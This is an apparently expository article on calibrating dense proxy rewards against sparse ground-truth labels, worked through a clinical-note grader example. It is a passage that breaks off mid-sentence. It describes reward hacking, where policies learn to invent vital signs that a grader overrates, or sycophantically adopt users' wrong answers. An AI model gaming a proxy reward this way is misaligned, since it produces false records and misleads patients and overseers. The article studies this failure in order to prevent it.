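# Calibrating dense proxy rewards against sparse ground truth without overfitting the calibration set

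## Dense scores, rare true outcomes and the calibration set

A dense proxy reward is a score that a developer can easily compute for every output of an AI system, or for every step the system takes. It stands in for the ground truth, which is the outcome that matters, such as an expert's verdict or the success of a task. The developer observes the true outcome for only a few outputs because it costs too much to measure or arrives too late. Recalibration uses those few outcomes to correct the proxy. A developer can pass the scores through a numerical map, retrain the model that produces them, or rewrite that model's instructions.

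The correction can overfit the few labelled outputs. It can also stop working once a model trains against it, because training changes the outputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) needed only about 100 labels to bring an AI judge's probabilities to their best quality. But on hard problems, the judge gave the trained model's outputs an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, while their true accuracy was 0.17.

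Suppose a company trains a language model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. An automated grader, a second language model with scoring instructions, gives each of 10,000 notes a score between 0 and 1 at almost no cost. Physicians then read 200 of the notes and score them on the same scale. Those 200 notes have both a proxy score and a true label, and they are the company's only evidence about whether the grader is right.

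The example follows an experiment on clinical notes in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026). The grader scored how complete a note was and was instructed to reward documented vital signs. It therefore overrated notes containing plausible vital signs that nobody had mentioned in the conversation.

### Why developers train on a proxy

The most obvious reason is price. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the price of a single human preference label at one dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a label from a frontier AI model at less than one cent. The grader's 10,000 scores would therefore cost under 100 dollars, while human labels for the same notes would cost between 10,000 and 100,000 dollars. Physicians probably charge more than that. Training also uses far more than 10,000 outputs. In *Efficiently Aligning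 Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used up to about 100,000 samples when they trained directly on scores from their "expert", a stronger AI model.

Delay is also a problem, because each batch of outputs in a training run must be scored before the model can be updated and produce the next batch. If physicians took a week to score each batch, the run would take too long to be practical, even if they were willing and able to judge every note.

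Dense scores also help with credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a long output made it succeed or fail. If a model takes forty steps on a problem and the only feedback is that the final answer was wrong, thirty-nine of those steps may have been fine. A score for each step would show where the mistake was.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. This explains why 200 human labels can be worth having alongside 10,000 machine scores. Averaging the machine scores removes nearly all the noise but none of the bias, so if the grader overrates invented vital signs, scoring more notes won't correct the error. The physicians' labels vary more, but their average should be close to the correct value.

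### Reward models, step rewards and automated graders

Proxies of this kind come in three main settings, and "dense" and "sparse" mean something slightly different in each.

A reward model is a model that learns to score outputs, usually from human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then adjusts the scores $R$ so that they predict the choices under the Bradley–Terry model, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) writes as

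$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A one-point lead for A predicts a 73% chance that people prefer it, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Adding five to every score changes no prediction, so a raw score of 3 means nothing by itself. The score is the dense signal, since it is available for any output, and the human comparisons are the sparse one. Even the comparisons are a stand-in for what users want: Lambert describes reward models as at best correlated with performance in use.

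Step rewards, or process rewards, score the stages of a multi-stage solution or task. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) formally contrasts them with outcome rewards. An outcome reward gives a solution of $n$ steps the sequence $(0, 0, \dots, 0, S)$, where $S$ is the score for the finished solution. A process reward gives it $(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n)$, where $s_k$ is the score for the work up to and including step $k$. A unit test can check a program in seconds, so the developer may have a true outcome for every attempt. These outcomes are still sparse because there is only one for perhaps forty steps, and someone has to read the steps to label them.

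Automated graders are language models instructed to score outputs, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the usual reward as the weighted fraction of criteria that the output satisfies. For example, a rubric for clinical notes might give 5 points for recording the change of medication, 3 for stating the follow-up plan and 2 for documenting vital signs. A note that records the medication change and documents vital signs but omits the follow-up plan would score 7/10, even if the vital signs were invented.

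*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows for medical searches against 41,180 criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. To check the grader, it used about 6,200 physician grades from HealthBench, an existing set of health conversations with rubrics. The grader's agreement with the physicians, measured by macro-F1, was 0.707. For each verdict, "met" or "not met", F1 combines how often the grader was right when it gave that verdict with how many of the physicians' verdicts of that kind it matched. Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores, so the rarer verdict counts equally.

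That check covers less than it seems to, because the physicians had graded other models' answers, not Google's summaries, and had used 34 criteria shared across many conversations. About 85% of the 41,180 criteria were specific to one conversation, and a grader could be worse at those than at the shared ones without the physician grades revealing it.

### What training does with the score

A policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over outputs $y$ for a prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise of this practice, which is the hope that raising the expected proxy reward also raises the expected true reward.

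Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, never uses the raw score alone. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes an advantage for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, suppose a grader scores four notes written from the same conversation 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which gives a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.224. Suppose also that the first note contains invented vital signs, so a physician would have given it 0.1, but would have agreed with the grader about the other three.

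| Note | Grader's score | Advantage | Physician's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented vital signs) | 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.1 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.45 | 0.7 | +1.34 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.34 | 0.3 | −0.45 |

One wrong score changes how strongly training encourages or discourages each of the four notes. Correcting A's score moves note C from mild discouragement to mild encouragement, even though the grader had scored C correctly.

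If the grader scores every note 0.1 too high, the mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Scores of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 produce exactly the same advantages as the grader's scores in the table, though the differences are a tenth of the size and might be pure noise. Lambert notes this bias towards groups with little variation and describes a variant of GRPO that drops the division, but the variant gives less weight to hard problems where only one or two attempts succeed.

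Most training on human preferences adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over outputs of the new policy, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and grows when the new policy favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. Training then seeks the policy that maximises

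$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

This problem has an exact solution, the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ back in. The objective becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

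Dandapanthula and colleagues call $\beta$ the optimisation pressure. At $\beta = 0$ the policy stays where it started, and as $\beta$ grows the policy gives up more of its old habits for each extra point of reward. (Lambert attaches $\beta$ to the penalty instead, which puts the reward divided by $\beta$ in the exponent and reverses the meaning of a large value.)

Small differences in score become large differences in probability. Suppose 2% of the starting policy's notes contain invented vital signs, and the grader scores those notes 0.9 and all others 0.6. The ideal policy produces invented vital signs in 2.7% of notes at $\beta = 1$, 29% at $\beta = 10$ and 89% at $\beta = 20$. If physicians would score those notes 0.1 and agree with the grader about the rest, the grader's average rises from 0.61 for the starting policy to 0.87 at $\beta = 20$, while the physicians' average falls from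 0.59 to 0.15. This is over-optimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising as true quality falls. The notes with invented vital signs cause it, but a random sample of 200 notes from the starting policy would contain about four of them.

Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates this ideal. Lambert says many developers of reasoning models leave out the KL penalty, partly because their rewards come from checking answers and are harder to over-optimise. Without the penalty, the formula sets no limit on how far the policy moves, and the length of the run matters much more.

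### Dividing up 200 labels

The company cannot use the same 200 labels both to correct the grader and to test the correction, because a flexible enough correction will match any labels it was fitted to. The standard remedy is to split the labels into a training portion for fitting the correction, a validation portion for choosing between candidate corrections, and a test portion for measuring the chosen one once, at the end. The company might use 100, 50 and 50 labels for these portions. The first 150 make up the calibration set, since they all influence the corrected grader, and the last 50 are the held-out set.

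Fifty held-out labels give only a rough estimate of how often the corrected grader agrees with the physicians. If it agrees on 40 of the 50 notes, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% margin of roughly eleven percentage points either way. The company could not tell that grader from one that agrees 85% of the time. Moving more labels into the held-out set would narrow the margin but leave fewer for the correction.

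Choosing between corrections can take more labels than making them. When Ye and Benton rewrote their grader's rubric for a story-writing task, they wrote each new version using 10 stories graded by the AI expert. They then used 800 more graded stories to rank 20 candidate rubrics and kept the best three. The 50 prompts behind those 800 stories came from the 150 they had set aside for evaluation, so the evaluation set is not strictly held out.

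Outputs from the same prompt should also stay on the same side of a split. Four notes on one consultation share a patient, an illness and most of their content, so a correction fitted on three of them has an advantage on the fourth that it wouldn't have on a note from a new consultation. Lambert reports a related problem from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. Its developers had people rank four to nine answers per prompt. Nine answers yield 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap so heavily that the reward model overfit when the developers shuffled them into the data as if they were independent.

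### When the "truth" is another AI model

Physicians are too expensive for most experiments on this problem, so researchers often substitute a reference judge, a stronger or costlier AI model whose scores stand in for ground truth. Dandapanthula and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra because no physicians were available to review thousands of notes, and they list this as a limitation. Ye and Benton used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to judge stories by the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 to judge research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. They chose these pairings to imitate the gap in ability between human experts and the models they train.

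Using an AI judge in place of physicians allows measurements that few projects could otherwise afford. *Rubric Dropout*, for example, has both its training judge and a stronger "gold" judge grade the same responses at regular checkpoints, which shows when their grades diverge. Failures found this way are also fairly convincing, because a method that cannot recover a consistent AI judge's verdicts from a few labels is unlikely to do better with physicians, who disagree with one another.

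Successes are harder to interpret because two AI judges can share a weakness, such as a preference for confident prose, and an error they share produces no gap between them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this risk by using the unanimous verdict of three frontier models from different companies, but still describes the panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". The panel's members agree with human graders in medicine and science about as well as humans agree with each other, with a macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100. But the panel and the training judge use the same rubric, so if it rewards the wrong thing, both of them will too.

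The number of labels needed may not carry over to human experts either. Repeated scores from Claude Opus 4.1 for the same grading task varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100. If human experts' scores vary more, a method that needed 3,000 labels from the AI judge could need many more from experts.

A stronger model does not always agree more closely with experts. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain discharge instructions to simulated hospital patients, compared three judges with physicians on the quality of the conversations. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation, was 0.276 for a small judge running locally and 0.291 and 0.282 for two frontier models. Most conversations had earned a 4 or 5 out of 5, which left few differences to rank, and the physicians also struggled to agree on an order. Judges can do much better on narrower questions.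 *ClinConsensus* (2026) tested its judge on 82,500 held-out decisions about whether a medical answer met a given criterion, and the judge's macro-F1 was 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another.

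## What it means for a proxy reward to be calibrated

Researchers use "calibrated" for several properties of a proxy, and a proxy can have one without the others. The company's grader might match the physicians on average, match them at each score, or rank the notes in the same order as they do. The company also needs a model trained on the grader's scores to write notes that physicians approve of, which is a separate property.

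Suppose from here on that a physician either accepts a note or rejects it. Let $S$ be an output's proxy score and $Y$ its true outcome, here 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Let $h(x,y)$ be the true value of output $y$ for prompt $x$, here the chance that a physician accepts the note.

### Four properties

A proxy is correct on average for a policy $\pi$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[S] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y].$$

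If physicians accept 60% of the policy's notes, a calibrated proxy's scores must average 0.6. The average score and the acceptance rate can differ under another policy, and a later section covers tests for that.

A proxy is correct at each score level if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y \mid S = s] = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ that occurs under } \pi.$$

A proxy reward is calibrated for a policy if, among the policy's outputs at each score, the fraction accepted equals the score. For example, physicians accept 80% of the notes that the grader scores 0.8 and 30% of those it scores 0.3. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) defines a calibrated reward model this way, and "calibrated" on its own has this meaning below. A calibrated proxy's average score also equals the average acceptance rate for the same policy, because both are averages over the score levels with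 the same weights.

A proxy orders outputs correctly if, for any two outputs $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt,

$$S(x,y) > S(x,y') \quad \text{exactly when} \quad h(x,y) > h(x,y').$$

This condition doesn't mention a policy and doesn't compare outputs to different prompts.

Finally, a proxy is safe to optimise if the policy $\pi_S$ that results from training on it is at least as good as the starting policy:

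$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}[Y] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y].$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold to define a hackable proxy as one whose optimal policy earns less true reward than a reference policy. The definition comes from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which applies it only to proxies that correlate with true reward, since a bad result from training on an unrelated score isn't really reward hacking.

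Even a grader that gives every note the same score meets this threshold, because training on it leaves the policy unchanged. Dandapanthula and colleagues use a more demanding standard called regret, which is how far $\pi_S$ falls short of the policy that training on the truth itself would produce, with the KL penalty counted for both policies.

A stricter definition of safety is nearly impossible to satisfy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Suppose three notes have true values of 0, 0.8 and 1 and proxy scores of 0, 0.2 and 1, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that always writes the middle note averages 0.2 on the proxy and 0.8 in true value. A policy that writes the worst note half the time and the best note half the time averages 0.5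 on both, so switching to it raises the expected proxy score but lowers the expected true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can mix outputs in any proportions, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* describes the exception as a proxy equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, and rejects the definition as too restrictive.

### Well-behaved proxies that produce bad policies

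A proxy reward that is correct on average can still mislead training, because its errors can cancel. Suppose half the notes are brief and half are padded. Physicians accept 70% of the brief notes and 30% of the padded ones, while the grader gives brief notes 0.4 and padded notes 0.6. The average score and the overall acceptance rate are both 0.5. Training towards the higher score eventually produces only padded notes, which raises the average score to 0.6 but lowers the acceptance rate to 30%.

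Correct order and calibration are independent. Halving every score from a perfect grader preserves the order but makes the scores miscalibrated. In a milder case, the judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* was overconfident on hard mathematics problems but still scored a correct answer above a wrong one in 89% of pairs.

Conversely, a calibrated grader can rank notes in the wrong order when the calibration check pools different prompts. Suppose the company samples the same number of notes for one routine consultation and one complex one.

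| Consultation | Grader's score | Share of that consultation's notes | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.73 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Routine | 0.27 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Complex | 0.73 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Complex | 0.27 | 90% | 0.2 |

Of the notes that score 0.73, 90% come from routine consultations and 10% from complex ones. Physicians accept 80% of the routine notes and 10% of the complex ones, so they accept $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$ overall. Of the notes that score 0.27, 10% are routine and 90% are complex, with acceptance rates of 90% and 20%, so physicians accept $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$. The grader is perfectly calibrated, yet within each type of consultation it gives the worse notes the higher score. Its scores mainly reflect whether a consultation is routine or complex, which is useless for training because the policy doesn't choose its consultations.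 Half of all consultations are routine, so if training pushes the policy to write only notes that score 0.73, the average proxy score rises from 0.50 to 0.73 while acceptance falls from 50% to 45%.

With a single prompt, and with training that follows the exact KL formula from the previous section, this can't happen. If the proxy is calibrated over everything the starting policy can produce, then

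$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}[Y] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y e^{\beta S}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta S}]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[S e^{\beta S}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta S}]} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}[S] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[S] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y].$$

The second equality replaces $Y$ with its average at each score level, which equals $S$ under calibration. The inequality holds because the formula shifts probability towards higher scores. Correctly ordered scores also guarantee that the true average doesn't fall, since higher scores then mean higher true values.

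In real training, one set of model weights produces every note, so training doesn't follow the formula for each prompt separately. Suppose the model can learn to add a full medication history either to every note or to none. In routine consultations, adding it raises the grader's score by 0.4 and the chance of acceptance by 0.1. In complex ones, where the history obscures the main finding, it lowers the score by 0.1 and the chance of acceptance by 0.5. The grader correctly ranks notes with and without the history in both kinds of consultation. But if the two kinds are equally common, adding the history to every note raises the average score by 0.15 and lowers acceptance by 20 percentage points.

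### Rare outputs with inflated scores

The guarantee also requires the proxy to be right about every output, however rare. Dandapanthula and colleagues use a simple model to show the effect of a small exception. In their model, the starting policy produces bad outputs with probability $\epsilon$. A bad output has a true value of $-1$ and a proxy score of $+\gamma$, and a good output has 0 for both.

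Take $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The proxy is wrong by 1.5 on 1% of outputs and exactly right on the other 99%. Its average error is $0.01 \times 1.5 = 0.015$ and its mean squared error is $0.01 \times 1.5^2 = 0.0225$, both of which look excellent. The KL formula multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\beta S}$, so at $\beta = 10$ the share of bad outputs becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times e^{10 \times 0.5}}{0.01 \times e^{10 \times 0.5} + 0.99 \times e^{0}} = \frac{1.484}{1.484 + 0.99} \approx 0.60.$$

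| Optimisation pressure $\beta$ | Bad outputs | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.005 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| 20 | 99.6% | 0.50 | −1.00 |

Training on the true values at $\beta = 10$ would instead have cut the bad outputs to about one in two million.

Making the bad outputs rarer helps less than one might expect. They reach half of the policy's outputs at $\beta = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, which is 9.2 in this example. If they were ten times rarer, the mean squared error would also be ten times smaller, but the required pressure would rise only to 13.8. (How many labels it takes to find them depends on which outputs the company labels, the subject of a later section.)

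Dandapanthula and colleagues found the same pattern with a real model. They asked Qwen3.8-27B trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and let it choose only between the correct answer and the user's. It chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time. They then applied the exact formula with a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, and at $\beta = 4$ that rate rose to 37.7%. The ground truth came from the dataset rather than from another AI judge.

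### What the usual measures test

| Measure | Calculation | Property it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | Average of $S - Y$ | Correct on average |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Group outputs into bins by score, take the gap between average score and average outcome in each bin, and average the gaps weighted by bin size | Calibration |
| Brier score | Average of $(S - Y)^2$ for outcomes of 0 or 1 | Calibration and informativeness together |
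| Rank correlation | Agreement between the order by score and the order by true value | Order |
| AUROC | Chance that a random good output scores above a random bad one, counting ties as half | Order, for outcomes of 0 or 1 |

If physicians accept half of all notes, a grader that scores every note 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but it is useless because it gives good and bad notes the same score. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports ECE but does not use it to choose between rewards.

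The Brier score exposes the constant grader. If physicians accept a fraction $p$ of the notes that score $s$, the expected squared error at that score is

$$(s - p)^2 + p(1 - p).$$

The first term is zero only when $s = p$, so a grader minimizes its Brier score only by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule. The second term measures how much uncertainty the score leaves. The constant grader has a Brier score of 0.25. A grader that correctly gives half the notes 0.9 and the other half 0.1 also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.09.

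Order measures can mislead when they pool prompts. The grader in the table of routine and complex consultations has a pooled AUROC of 0.73, but within either consultation its AUROC is 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Training only makes comparisons within a consultation.

All five measures can miss rare outputs with inflated scores. In the model above, ECE is only 0.015. AUROC is zero, since every bad output scores above every good one, but a random sample of 200 outputs has a 13% chance of containing no bad outputs, which leaves AUROC undefined. Real graders also face ordinary bad outputs that they score correctly. Suppose another 10% of outputs have both a true value and a proxy score of $-1$. AUROC then rises to 0.91, while the overrated outputs still make up 63% of the optimised policy's outputs at $\beta = 10$. A direct test of whether a proxy is safe to optimise needs true labels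 on outputs from a policy trained on that proxy, so no measure on a fixed sample can provide one.

For reward models trained on comparisons, "calibrated" often refers instead to the predicted probability that one answer is better than another. *WildReward* (2026) computes this probability from the gap between the two answers' scores and measures its ECE. A model can do well on this test even if its individual scores are meaningless as probabilities. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* applied the logistic function to the raw scores of one such model, and the resulting probabilities implied that 90% of answers were correct, when 47% were. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) had reward models pick the best of four answers and found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect.

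*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley–Terry reward model fits people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting one changes with the policy that produced the answers they compared.

### Checking a dense reward against task success

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, ran several of these checks on a dense reward for agents that carry out tasks on simulated websites. Each task has a program that inspects the site's database and decides whether the agent succeeded. That is the ground truth, and no AI judge is involved in it. The dense reward comes from a progress score $\Psi$, the weighted fraction of conditions that the agent has met, such as visiting a required page or creating the right record. At each step the agent earns

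$$\mathbf{1}[\text{success}] + 0.5\,(\Psi_{\text{after}} - \Psi_{\text{before}}) - 0.2 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{rejected update}] - 0.01.$$

The progress terms cancel when added up over an episode, leaving half the difference between final and initial progress. An agent therefore can't collect extra reward by repeatedly undoing and redoing a step.

One test used attempts at held-out tasks by partly trained agents to compare both the cumulative dense reward and the final progress score with success. The calibration curve for final progress lay close to the diagonal, so agents that finished with a score of 0.7 succeeded about 70% of the time. The success rate also rose almost steadily from the lowest tenth of scores to the highest. A reward for visible activity, such as clicks and form edits, was far too optimistic. An AI judge that looked at the rendered pages did better, but it overestimated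 progress when a page looked right and the database behind it was wrong.

This is a favourable case, since the progress score and the success test are both based on the same database. The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of each condition as necessary for success. If every condition were strictly necessary, every attempt with a final score below 1 would have failed, so agents must have been able to succeed without meeting some of them.

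Their most useful measure for training is probably the high-progress failure rate, the share of attempts with final progress above 0.8 that failed. Training pushes a policy towards high scores, so errors in those scores do the most damage. The company could measure a similar rate by checking how often physicians reject its highest-scoring notes.

### A model's confidence in its own answers

A separate line of research trains models with "calibration rewards", but it calibrates a model's confidence in its own answers. For example, answers that a medical model gives with 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten. The two subjects are easy to confuse because they use the same measures.

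One method of this kind is RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The model states a confidence $q$ with each answer and receives

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - (q - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}])^2.$$

A correct answer with $q = 0.9$ earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns $-0.81$. A correct answer never earns less than 0 and a wrong one never earns more than 0, so the model can't gain by giving wrong answers and reporting low confidence. A logarithmic penalty is unbounded, so a correct answer with low confidence could earn less than a wrong answer with zero confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu et al., 2026) doesn't use stated confidence and instead measures how often a model's repeated answers agree in meaning. Both methods need to know which answers are correct to compute the reward, but a dense proxy is needed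 because that knowledge is scarce.

The two subjects overlap when an answer's stated confidence distorts its proxy reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence rating, either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10 out of 10, to otherwise identical answers. Reward models tended to score the confident version higher, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair. This is an ordinary proxy error, and they suspect it explains why models become overconfident after training on human preferences.

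### Whether only the order matters

Calibrating the scores is unnecessary if training only needs to know which outputs are better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) similarly argues that a reward model has to identify good responses, so it needs to match the true reward only up to an increasing transformation, which changes the scores but keeps their order.

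Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-$n$ sampling, where a developer generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, for example, squaring them all never changes the winner. In KL-penalised training on a single prompt, a correct order guarantees that the true average won't fall, but the spacing of the scores determines how far the policy moves. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

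GRPO also depends on the spacing between scores. Suppose four notes have true values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the grader scores them all correctly except the second, which it gives 0.3. The order is still correct, but the group's mean falls from 0.475 to 0.375 and the second note moves from above the mean to below it, so training discourages a good note. The scale also matters when a developer adds the score to another reward, or when one model must serve many prompts, as with the medication histories.

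The best direct evidence in the sources partly supports Sun and colleagues. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* trained the same small model on two versions of a judge that differed only in how they produced a probability. One version had about half the calibration error of the other on the model's own outputs (ECE 0.074 against 0.141), but their AUROCs were close (0.956 and 0.943). The model trained with the better-calibrated judge solved 76.8% of the test problems, against 75.5% with the other judge, and the 95% interval for the difference was −0.5 to 3.1 points. Halving the calibration error therefore brought no clear benefit, although a single training run per judge could easily miss a small one. In 57% of the groups, the model's eight answers were all correct or all wrong, so neither judge could rank a correct answer above a wrong one.

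Even when a proxy only needs to rank outputs correctly, its ranking has to be right for the outputs that training will favour. In the model of rare outputs with inflated scores, two random outputs from the starting policy are equally good 98% of the time, and the proxy correctly gives them equal scores. It misranks the other 2% of pairs, but those are the only pairs whose scores differ, so they alone determine what the policy learns.

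## How labelled data is overfitted and how held-out labels can be reused

A corrected grader can perform worse than expected even before any model trains against it. The company has only 200 physician labels, and most of what it does to improve the grader also makes the grader look better on those labels than it is on new notes.

This overfitting can happen in three ways. A correction can have too many adjustable parameters for the number of labels. The company can compare many corrections on the same labels and keep the best, which favours corrections that happen to fit those labels well. Or it can use each score to design the next candidate, so that later candidates pick up quirks of the labels even though nobody fitted them to those labels directly.

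### Corrections with too many parts

Suppose physicians accept 80% of notes at every grader score, so the scores contain no information. The best possible correction then predicts 0.8 for every note and has a Brier score of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The company doesn't know this. It sorts its $n$ labelled notes by score, divides them into $m$ equal bins, and predicts for each bin the share of notes that physicians accepted there. The expected Brier score is

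$$0.16\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right) \text{ on the calibration set}, \qquad 0.16\left(1 + \frac{m}{n}\right) \text{ on new notes}.$$

Each bin's average lies closer to its own labels than the true rate does, which lowers the first number. It also misses the true rate by chance, which raises the second. With 100 labels the two numbers separate quickly:

| Bins | Labels per bin | Brier score on the calibration set | Brier score on new notes |
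|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.158 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.152 | 0.168 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.128 | 0.192 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.320 |

With 100 bins, the correction matches every label in the calibration set, but it gives a new note the verdict on one old note with a similar score. It therefore agrees with the physicians on only 68% of new notes, while accepting every note would give 80% agreement.

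Fifty held-out labels would easily show that the 100-bin correction overfits, but they would be too few to show whether five bins work better than one. Using fewer bins or more labels would fix the overfitting. A grader's written instructions can overfit in the same way if they describe peculiarities of the labelled examples.

### The best of many candidates

Even a correction with no adjustable parts can overfit if the company picks it from a crowd. Suppose 50 graders each truly agree with physicians on 80% of notes, and the company tests all of them on the same 100 labels. The standard error of each measured agreement rate is

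$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winning grader will therefore appear to agree about 89% of the time, 9 points better than it is. The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels:

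| Candidates | 100 labels | 400 labels | 1,600 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 points | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 9.0 points | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 13.0 points | 6.5 points | 3.2 points |

Real candidates are rarely independent. Fifty versions of one prompt tend to fail on the same notes, and the luck they share moves all their scores together without changing their ranking. If the correlation between any two graders' results is 0.75, the inflation falls from 9 points to 4.5.

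When all the graders are equally good, the company loses nothing by its choice, and its only mistake is to believe the 89%. But if one grader is better than the rest, the company can also choose a worse one. If one grader has a true agreement of 85% and the other 49 have 80%, the better one gets the highest score on 100 labels only about one time in five.

A standard calculation gives the number of labels that would rule out large errors for every candidate at once. For one grader, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured agreement on $n$ labels differs from the true agreement by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\tau^2}$. The union bound says that the chance of at least one such error among $k$ graders is at most $k$ times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the same bound in their analysis of machine learning competitions. Setting $2ke^{-2n\tau^2}$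 equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\tau^2}.$$

For 50 graders, a 5% failure probability and a tolerance of 5 points, this is $\ln(2000)/0.005$, or about 1,520 labels. A single grader would need about 740 and 5,000 graders about 2,440, because $k$ appears only inside the logarithm. The tolerance has a much larger effect on the number of labels needed. With 100 labels, the bound only guarantees that all 50 measurements are within 19.5 points of the truth.

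### Candidates that depend on earlier scores

The bound applies only if the company chooses all the candidates without looking at the labels. If one candidate's score influences the choice of the next, the next candidate depends on the same labels that will be used to test it, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

Blum and Hardt show how much damage this can do with an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. Suppose an attacker submits graders that accept or reject each of 100 labelled notes by coin flip, and learns exactly how often each grader agrees with the physicians. On new notes, such graders are right half the time. The attacker keeps the graders that scored above 50% and submits a final grader that takes their majority vote on each note. Each grader kept is right on slightly more than half of these 100 notes, and the vote combines these small advantages into a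 larger one.

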